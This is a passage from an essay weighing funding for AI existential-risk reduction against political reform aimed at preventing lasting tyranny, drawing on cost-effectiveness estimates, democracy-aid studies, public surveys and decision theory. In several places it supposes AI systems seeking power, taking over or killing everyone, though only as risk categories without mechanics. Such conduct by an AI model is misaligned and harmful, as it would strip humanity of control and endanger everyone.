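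Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that controls the Earth but cannot deal with a few colonists on Mars.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This matters a great deal in a comparison with tyranny, because an authority that could stop any dangerous project anywhere would have the powers that Caplan fears in a world government. If such an authority is the most likely route to safety, the gains in the bottom row of the table depend on it ruling well.

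Thorstad's objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, but his opponents need only a modest chance that it is true. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a one-in-ten chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and otherwise stays the same. The 10% cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average. Thorstad would have to show that the chance is less than about 1 in 180 to bring that average below one century.

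### What money buys in AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) avoids the dispute about the distant future by counting only people now alive. The US government values preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so Jones points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending 5% of national income annually. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% in most scenarios and more than 20% in some. For the United States, 1% is over $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

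Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that even a small risk justifies large investments. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing for everyone, and find that the planner might prefer not to build the most powerful AI if the risk could not be reduced to zero.

These papers are about how much safety would be worth if money could buy it, but they don't show whether any particular spending would improve safety. Jones's recommendation depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

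*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates several ways to estimate how much an intervention reduces risk. It calls randomised trials impossible because they would need many worlds, some with the programme and some without. It calls natural experiments "unlikely", and dividing the credit for survival fairly among everyone who contributed "even more impossible" than a trial. The essay recommends estimating intermediate outputs, which in AI safety could mean trained researchers or methods that find hidden aims in a model. A funder can count these outputs, but somebody still has to guess how much each one lowers the chance of extinction.

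*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes such a guess for existential risks in general. It assumes that the risk over the century is 1% and that spending $1 billion every year until 2100 would lower it to 0.99%. Each year's spending then reduces the risk by about 1.3 in a million and saves an expected 330,000 years of life among people already alive, at about $3,000 per year of life. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the model gives a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The best malaria charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions a donor who cares only about present people should fund them instead.

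The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that $1 billion a year cuts the risk by one-hundredth. Other guesses are very different. One attempt to model the benefits of improving powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office, suggested that $100 million a year for ten years could lower existential risk by a full percentage point, nearly 8,000 times as much per dollar. Its developers warned readers to be extremely cautious about the absolute numbers. The estimates are so far apart that AI safety could rank almost anywhere among a donor's causes, depending on which estimate the donor believes.

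### What money buys in political reform

Researchers can measure political reform more directly, because governments change often and there are many of them. In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007) studied spending by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) on election monitoring, legal reform, civic groups and similar work abroad. They separated this spending from aid for other purposes, such as health and farming. They estimated each country's starting level of democracy and usual rate of change, then tested whether it was more democratic than expected in years when it received more democracy aid. They also accounted for economic growth, war, neighbouring democracies and other influences.

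An extra $10 million in democracy aid raised a country's score by about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale based on Freedom House ratings. That is over six years of normal progress, since the average country gained 0.04 points in an ordinary year. But the average country received only $2.3 million a year, enough to raise its score by about 0.06 points. Other kinds of aid had no clear effect.

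USAID may have sent money to countries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Finkel and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each country, which removes the influence of any characteristic that doesn't change over time, and with checks for whether democracy was attracting the aid. The effect on the Freedom House score remained about as large. These methods are good but cannot rule out every hidden cause. Other researchers used the same data to study how well countries ran elections and found no consistent benefit from the aid.

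There is less evidence on how long the gains last. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt research finds U.S. assistance for democracy building works* (2005) reports that the effects continued for two or three years. Spending on human rights was associated with more reported violations, perhaps because groups with American money document abuses that would otherwise go unrecorded. Vanderbilt University's *U.S. assistance for democracy building still working* (2007) reports that the effect was smaller but remained after a follow-up study accounted for Iraq, which received 31% of all American democracy assistance in 2004. The effect was strongest in poorer and more divided countries.

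Later results were much worse. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, studied 145 countries using V-Dem's 100-point index of electoral democracy. Between 1992 and 2000, $10 million bought about seven points, but between 2001 and 2014 it bought about a third of a point. A change in the spending records may explain some of the fall, but Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014*, still describe it as dramatic. In the 1990s many countries had just lost communist or military rulers, so a small amount of aid may have had a large effect.

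The 2018 report also gives direct evidence that extra money achieves more where less has been spent. An extra $10 million raised the score by half a point in a country that had received nothing, but by only a quarter of a point in one that had averaged $200 million a year. Beyond $200–300 million a year, more money achieved almost nothing. Steady funding worked better than volatile funding. The American government closed USAID in July 2025. This should make additional money from other donors more valuable in countries that lost their funding, although such a sudden stop is also the kind of instability that weakened the effects.

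Aid also worked best in countries that were neither very democratic nor very autocratic, and worse in those where democracy was already declining. It helps least where tyrants are already secure, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent a lasting tyranny. The team's advice on where to spend has also changed. In the later data, aid worked better in ethnically homogeneous countries, but the team had earlier found that it worked better in divided ones.

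Randomised trials give firmer evidence on smaller reforms. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Some were told that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost. Audits cut missing spending from about 28% of the total to 19%. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect. Brazil chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, found that those audited before had about 8% less corruption when auditors returned.

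Later trials have failed to replicate some encouraging results. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009) that deaths of young children fell by a third within a year after Ugandan villagers met health workers to discuss their clinics' performance. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later ran a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres. Over 20 months the quality of treatment improved somewhat, but child mortality did not fall.

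Audits in Indonesia and Brazil have good evidence behind them, over periods of one to several years. To count them as work against a thousand-year tyranny, somebody would have to estimate how honest road building in a village changes the chance that the whole world falls under oppressive rule, which no trial can show. AI safety lacks even a short-term measure, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction or how long it lasts. This difference favours political reform if the aim is to help people now, but favours neither cause if the aim is to affect the next ten centuries, because both then depend on an estimated link between today's results and a distant event.

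### Improving the future that survives

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) challenges putting survival first, though he too is concerned about the distant future. He models the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve.

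He suggests that *S* is about 80% and *F* about 10%, which gives the future 8% of its possible value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise *S* to 100% and the total to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise *F* to 100% and the total to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. With *S* at 99% and *F* at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. Forethought's supplement also gives a lower end, with *S* at 65%, *F* at 50% and a ratio of 1.9.

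The supplement adds an argument about bad government. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The average *F* is 10%. But 95% of catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so someone who prevents one has probably done so there. The future they save is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best possible one, about a fifth of the 10% average. If misgovernment makes both extinction and oppression more likely, preventing extinction without improving government will often save a badly run society that then achieves little of what it could.

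MacAskill proposes to raise *F* partly by stopping a few people from concentrating power in their own hands. Most of his programme, though, aims to make good futures better rather than to fight tyranny and poverty, and some of his other proposals concern the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space. A thousand years of misery followed by a full recovery would hardly change *F*, because ten centuries are such a small part of the future he has in mind. His argument supports political reform mainly where it prevents lock-in or reduces lasting damage, and gives little support to reform whose benefits stop after a few generations.

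Readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* on LessWrong questioned his estimate of the risk. He replied that the chance of catastrophe only had to be below 90% for *F* to offer the larger gains, but accepted that his argument weakens greatly as that chance rises. With *F* at 10% and a 20% chance of survival, which is close to what many of the people most worried about AI believe, the ratio falls from 36 to about two.

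The ratio also depends on what counts as the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks even a world free of its worst faults might fall far short of the best. Someone who would be satisfied with a free, prosperous and peaceful civilisation could put *F* at 90%. If *S* is 80%, there is then more than twice as much to gain from raising *S* as from raising *F*. This disagreement is hard to settle because there is no way to measure how good the best future would be.

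MacAskill himself regards tractability as the strongest objection. A laboratory can work on AI safety and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment without anyone's permission, but improving the long-run future usually means persuading governments to cooperate. Building a new field may also take years, and superintelligent AI may already exist by then. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on *F* has about 100 times the scale of work on *S*, is 10–100 times more neglected and is 10–100 times less tractable, which together would make it between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable. They claim only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that they do not put much weight on the result. Their best reason for optimism is that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade or so ago, when hardly any organisation worked on it, but research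 and new institutions changed this.

Preventing extinction may also become less neglected. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. If voters come to believe in the danger, governments may spend heavily on preventing extinction, and an additional private dollar might then do more good elsewhere.

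### A combined example

As an illustration, suppose 10,000 good centuries lie ahead and life under the tyranny would be neutral. One programme cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Another, at the same cost, cuts the risk of the thousand-year tyranny by 1 in 100. The same formula as before gives the loss from the tyranny, with *r* as the probability of recovery.

| Programme | Expected loss if the disaster happens | Gain in good centuries |
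|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Tyranny, 1 in 100, *r* = 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Tyranny, 1 in 100, *r* = 0.99 | 109.9 | 1.1 |
| Tyranny, 1 in 100, *r* = 0.9 | 1,009 | 10 |

The work against extinction does ten times as much good as the political work if recovery is certain, but only a tenth as much if recovery has a one in ten chance of failing. The two do equal good when the probability of recovery, *r*, is about 99.1%, and nothing in the historical record justifies that much confidence.

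The comparison favours the political programme, however, by assuming that it changes the probability a hundred times as much for the same money. Caplan put the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, so a cut of 1 percentage point would remove a fifth of it. With *r* at 0.95, a cut of about 0.2 percentage points would match the extinction programme, and with *r* at 0.5, about 0.02 percentage points would.

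Nobody knows what any of these cuts in risk would cost. The cautious assumption is that $1 billion a year until 2100 reduces existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000, which comes to about $80 billion. On the optimistic guess about powerful institutions, the same cut costs $10 million. Spending $80 billion on democracy aid over ten years would give each of the 145 countries that Finkel and his colleagues studied about $55 million a year. At the rate they found after 2001, that would raise each country's democracy score by under two points out of 100, and perhaps only while the money lasted. It is hard to believe that this would cut the risk of a worldwide tyranny by 1 in 500. A campaign for checks on military AI in the few countries that lead its development might achieve that cut for far less, but there is no study of such a campaign to cite.

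The extinction programme's gain also depends on humanity surviving for those 10,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, as in Thorstad's simple model, a cut of 1 in 10,000 is worth only 0.0005 centuries. A cut of 1 in 100 in the risk of tyranny is then worth about 0.036 centuries, some seventy times as much, even if recovery is certain.

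## Surveys and experiments on how people rank the two

Philosophers and economists have judged how bad each outcome would be, and psychologists have asked the public to do the same. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to over 2,000 people in Britain and the United States.

### Parfit's question in a survey

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of the 99% in Parfit's war because they thought recovery would seem more plausible with more survivors. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order. They then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding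 extinction "uniquely bad".

This amounts to judging extinction more than twice as bad as the catastrophe with survivors. The answers therefore don't show whether someone thinks extinction is three times as bad or a million times as bad.

Other participants read one of four changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave no future. In the fourth and most optimistic, the survivors would recover and people would then live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

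| Sample | Basic question | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder | Good future promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| American public | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students | 37 | – | – | – | 77 |
| People whose main cause is existential risk | 86 | – | – | – | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity has nearly as many victims as one that kills everyone. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that focus, and both did so among British participants. Among Americans, the effect of the sterility version was too small to rule out chance. That version comes closest to Torres's distinction between dying out and being gone, because nobody dies early.

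Doubt about recovery could also explain the majority's answer. Someone who cared only about the distant future would still give that answer if she thought the survivors had less than an even chance of rebuilding. The reminder said only that they could recover, whereas the optimistic version guaranteed it. The researchers suggest that the better future explains the rise from 50% to 77% in Britain, but greater confidence in recovery (a higher *r*) may explain part of it.

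The last row of the table comes from 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These participants judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This judgment may lead people to work on existential risk, or they may learn it from others in the movement, but the study's data don't show which.

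None of these versions mentioned tyranny, and it is hard to guess how participants would have answered if they had. A tyranny need not kill most people at the outset, so participants who count immediate deaths might see a wider gap between tyranny and extinction. But the same people might overlook forty generations of oppression, because that is also a long-term consequence.

### Extinction against poverty and health care

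*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies conducted in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. Participants in three of the studies judged whether human extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. In each of the three, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, and most of the rest said neither.

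How high a priority Americans gave to reducing the risk of human extinction depended heavily on the question. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that this should be society's "very highest priority". But when another 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average. Health care came first and poverty second, followed by education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes came lower. Extinction's ranks varied more than they would have if people had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

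Ranking forces people to put something lower, unlike agreeing with a statement, but even direct comparisons gave inconsistent results. Schubert and colleagues found that Americans thought funding work against extinction was more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security. Coleman and colleagues used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring a current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring work against extinction). Without any intervention, the average was +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in a different sample two months later.

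The ranking is also only loosely related to the choice between AI and tyranny. It covered extinction from any cause and did not include democracy or dictatorship. Participants who saw "reducing poverty" beside homelessness and transport may well have thought of poverty in their own country.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In one of two experiments aimed at changing these judgments, Coleman and colleagues had some participants first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but hardly changed how they ranked extinction against other issues.

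In the other experiment, participants spent 10–15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. Most could apply the method in practice questions, but the training did not change their priorities either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for people without the training. Perhaps people already roughly weigh probability and harm, or perhaps they set their priorities on other grounds, such as a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

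### What a popular ranking is evidence of

Philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion do so largely because it seems wrong to them, so they should also take other people's intuitions seriously. But an intuition deserves more weight if it survives reflection, and in Britain, reading a few sentences about the future doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The higher figure may not be the public's considered view, because a reminder that mentions only the future also suggests to participants which answer the researchers expect. A fairer reminder would also describe the victims.

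People who score better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is slight evidence that reflection favours that view, though skill at puzzles does not make anyone an authority on morals. Wide agreement does not make a view right either, since most societies accepted slavery for thousands of years. The surveys also leave out nearly everyone with something at stake, including the people who would live under the tyranny and those who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

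Public opinion more directly affects what governments can do. The median American in one of Coleman's studies wanted 11% of the world's income spent on reducing the risk of extinction, far above the 1% that Jones's model supports in most scenarios. Probably few respondents would still want 11% if the money came from hospitals.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They find that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. That finding is useful to campaigners, but it is weak evidence of which outcome people think is worse, since someone may avoid thinking about extinction because it is so frightening.

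### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Polls about AI usually measure how worried people are rather than what they would prioritize. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier surveys and finds that Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI, and that they worry about losing jobs and about threats to human existence. But many people choose "equally concerned and excited" when a survey offers it, so the apparent majority for concern depends partly on the answer options.

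Critics of the extinction debate often say it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

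The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but this difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such fall.

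Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate human extinction above a serious harm.

These experiments measure how a few headlines affect individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a minister has limited time to spend on AI.

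Some evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk.

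None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused both the investment in AI and the fear of extinction, so a link between them need not mean that the fear drove the investment. The evidence suggests that the warnings have not drawn much concern away from AI's present harms, but it does not settle whether they draw money or attention from work on poverty or dictatorship.

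### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum debated for a week a question close to the choice between preventing extinction and preventing tyranny. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) set out the proposition that the next unit of effort is better spent reducing the chance of "our extinction" than improving the futures in which "we survive". Users placed their picture on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add a comment. The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, shows the final spread as an image, without a count. The voters were forum users who chose to take part, so even an exact count would not represent the effective altruism movement, let alone the public.

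The vote is even harder to interpret because two people with the same priorities could have voted on opposite sides, depending on whether they followed the definitions. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "our" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI. If an AI killed every human and survived, that might not count as extinction. One voter, William Kiely, ignored this definition because he thought it was too far from the ordinary meaning. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed it and voted against the proposition, although he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention.

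The most common argument for working to prevent extinction was practical. Several people accepted that improving the future might matter more but did not know how to do it, and one asked for an example of such work from twenty years ago that still made a difference. Tremlett added that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, so he was uneasy about doing more to shape the future than preventing extinction. Another commenter wanted to get through the early years of dangerous technologies first and improve the world afterwards, but conceded that superintelligence might lock in the world's values during those years.

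Some voters on the other side doubted that the future would be good, especially if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Others thought all intelligent life was so unlikely to go extinct this century that there was little risk to reduce. One commenter expected AI to be easy to align with human wishes but hard to govern, so that governments or companies might use it to make a dystopia permanent.

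Many people rejected the choice between the two. A commenter in *Discussion Thread* said that promoting democracy would serve both aims and that it was unclear which would benefit more. jackva objected in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects divide along these lines, and that debating them in public makes the movement look out of touch with most people trying to do good.

### The move away from extinction

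In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that longtermists, people who give great weight to the very distant future, now more often worry about a few people seizing extreme power. A decade ago they mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. She gives several reasons for the change. AI systems understand human wishes better than many researchers had expected. AI is also advancing fast enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it. And the American government now shows less respect for the separation of powers.

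She is not sure these reasons justify the whole change, because most attempts to influence the distant future fade away, while extinction is permanent. Some of the change may also be social, since concentrated power is easier to discuss with allies who find extinction implausible. One reader, Tobias Häberli, thought the earlier focus on extinction had been unusual and remembered more talk of positive futures a decade ago. Another, Ben Millwood, questioned whether extinction is so special. Like Thorstad, he thought the case for preventing it depends on the danger passing. He also thought that if settling space ended the danger, it might make bad institutions just as permanent as extinction.

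MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future. He put the chance of an event before 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, but the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. An AI civilisation counts as survival in the first estimate, so someone who sees no value in such a civilisation would have to add the chance that AI kills everyone and its civilisation continues without humans. MacAskill thought this unlikely too, for much the same reasons as Greenblatt, but other readers disagreed.

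Concern about concentrated power extends beyond longtermists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and centralised power came second with 24%.

MacAskill also reported a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, and warned that it was tiny and probably biased by who chose to respond. Human power concentrated through AI ranked first as the area where one highly capable person should work, ahead of AI that seeks power for itself. But MacAskill estimates that AI safety already receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work on concentrated human power does, so a respondent could give that answer and still think an AI takeover is the greater danger.

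## Whether stakes or probabilities should set priorities

Someone who thinks extinction from AI would be worse than lasting tyranny, but that tyranny is more likely, still has to decide which to work on. Gregory Kavka described a choice with the same structure in a 1980 paper. In his view, nuclear deterrence carried a smaller risk of the worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of the lesser one, Soviet domination.

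### Kavka's principle

Kavka thought that neither of the usual rules fitted this choice. The chooser has no reliable numbers, but she is confident about which disaster is worse and which is likelier. She can't maximise expected value, because that requires figures for how bad and how likely each disaster is. She could follow maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that would ignore what she knows about likelihood.

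Kavka's alternative, which McMahan quotes, is the Disaster Avoidance Principle, under which a person with this kind of knowledge should choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster, graver or lesser. Kavka defended deterrence because he believed it gave a better chance than disarmament of avoiding both war and domination. But he conceded that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and it would matter far more to end up with the lesser disaster.

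McMahan, whose premises favour giving up the weapons, doubted that war under deterrence was less likely than domination under disarmament. Even if it was, he argued, Kavka's conclusion would not follow, because each policy also carries some risk of the other disaster. The Soviets might still come to dominate a nuclear-armed America, and a disarmed America might still suffer a nuclear war. The policies therefore have to be compared by their totals across both disasters, and knowing which individual risks are larger does not always show which total is larger. But McMahan, like Kavka, was willing to set his rule aside when one of the probabilities became extreme. He conceded that if disarmament made domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons even where his own premise favoured giving them up.

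### Two policies under several rules

An example with invented figures makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose governments are choosing between two policies for advanced AI, and at most one of the disasters can happen. Under policy A, rival countries each keep control of their own systems, with a 2% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of the thousand-year tyranny. Under policy B, a single world authority controls all the systems, with a 1% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of tyranny. Extinction loses 10,000 good centuries. By the formula for lost centuries, the tyranny loses 10 if recovery is certain and 1,009 if the chance of recovery is 90%.

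| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, recovery certain | 200.5 | 102 | B |
| Expected loss, 90% chance of recovery | About 250 | About 302 | A |
| Total chance of disaster | 7% | 21% | A |
| Worst possible outcome (maximin) | Extinction | Extinction | Tie |

By expected value, the policies are equally good if the tyranny would result in the loss of about 667 centuries, which corresponds to a recovery probability of about 93%. The historical record is consistent with probabilities above and below 93%, so two people who both use expected value could reasonably choose different policies.

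Minimising the total chance of disaster avoids the question of recovery, but it treats the disasters as equally bad. It would therefore rank a third policy, with a 6% chance of extinction and no chance of tyranny, above policy A. Choosing that policy would triple the risk of extinction to remove a 5% risk of tyranny. If recovery is certain, the expected loss would rise from 200.5 centuries to 600.

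Someone in the position Kavka describes, who knows only the order of the probabilities, faces a further problem. In this example the most likely disaster is tyranny under B, followed by tyranny under A, extinction under A and extinction under B. Changing their probabilities to 6%, 5%, 4% and 1% respectively keeps that order, but the total chance of disaster becomes 9% under A and 7% under B, so the principle now favours B. This is a numerical example of McMahan's objection, and it shows that the principle sometimes needs the kind of estimate Kavka designed it to avoid.

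Maximin ranks A and B equally because neither policy rules out extinction, and other rules that ignore probabilities have the same problem. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that considers both the best and the worst possible outcomes. The rule is indifferent between any two options that share both, as A and B do, since either could also end without a disaster. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis show that when people know only what each act might lead to, the rules that satisfy two natural axioms are those that look only at the extreme outcomes. Anyone who claims complete ignorance about the probabilities therefore has very little basis for choosing.

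When maximin does give an answer, the answer can be alarming. Under maximin, a policy that removed all risk of extinction by making the tyranny certain would rank above a free world with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

One could try to repair it by minimising the chance of extinction first and considering tyranny only to break ties. This rule selects B, but it would also accept guaranteed tyranny to lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results for two versions of the principle that policy should guard against catastrophe first. The results illustrate how hard it is to combine such a rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends an earlier set of impossibility results to cases where probabilities are unknown or values cannot be compared,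 which some defenders say the proofs don't cover. A defender can still reject one of the conditions in the proofs, since people disagree about whether rationality requires them.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

People usually lose money by insuring their houses, but they do it because the unlikely fire matters more than the likely saving. Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster* that a small chance of a great disaster can be the most important consideration in a decision, so the best choice may not be the one most likely to produce the best result. His example is climate change, and he adds that judging whether the chance is that important requires a moral judgment about how bad the disaster would be.

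This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A stranger might ask for your wallet and promise to use magic to create a quadrillion happy lives in return. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is a thousand happy lives. Handing over the wallet would be fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any moderate outcome that is certain.

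Most people think something has gone wrong here, but it is hard to say what. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a person with one year left to live who receives a long series of offers. Each offer lowers her chance of getting anything by a thousandth of its current level but makes the life she could win vastly longer. Every trade looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them she has exchanged a certain year for less than one chance in a billion trillion of an immense lifespan. To avoid this, she must either refuse a trade that offers a far greater reward at almost the same odds, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point.

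Hayden Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for example, that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on things they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient India. These are real problems, but they don't oblige anyone to give the stranger the wallet, because someone may be more certain that handing it over is a mistake than of any principle in the argument for doing it.

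Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. He sets his own at about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a risk counts. The result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. A person could split a 1% risk of extinction into so many separate ways of dying that each fell below the threshold, and then ignore them all.

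Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off also causes problems when many people each make a small contribution. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and 20,000 researchers each lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. Each could dismiss their own work as pointless, although together they would lower the risk by one percentage point.

A cut-off also assumes that people can recognise a tiny probability. *Existential Risk* points out that when an analysis finds an extremely small chance of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is badly wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. However, people could misuse this argument to inflate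 any risk, including the risk that refusing the stranger ends the world.

### Whether AI is such a case

Most published estimates of the total risk of extinction from AI are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is far above any cut-off that philosophers have seriously proposed for ignoring small probabilities, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. Anyone who calls concern about AI fanatical must first argue that these estimates are much too high.

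One person can change the risk only slightly. On the cautious guess that $80 billion spread over the century would lower existential risk by 1 in 10,000, a $1,000 donation lowers it by about 1 in 800 billion, which is still 2,500 times Monton's threshold. If the risk is one of extinction, the donation also saves about a hundredth of a life in expectation among the eight billion people now alive. It therefore has some value even without astronomical numbers of future people, though much less than its advocates usually claim.

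Small individual effects are also normal in collective work. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but people don't conclude that elections are unimportant. A sensible test is whether the work would be worthwhile if everyone who might do it did, and then whether one more person adds a fair share. A threshold strict enough to exclude the $1,000 donation to AI safety would also exclude the same donation to prevent a thousand-year tyranny, because nobody thinks one donor has a large effect on that either. Only benefits to people in the near future would then count, which favours political work and malaria charities.

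The forum post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that developers would give AI the right aims without heroic efforts. His colleagues asked whether he was over 99% sure and, if not, whether he should keep working on safety for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that "1% of huge is huge" but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become a hundred times less important. This seems right. Acting on a 1% chance is not fanatical, but at those odds other problems can easily become more important. The post suggests that one of them is how society will use an AI that works as intended.

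### What large stakes permit

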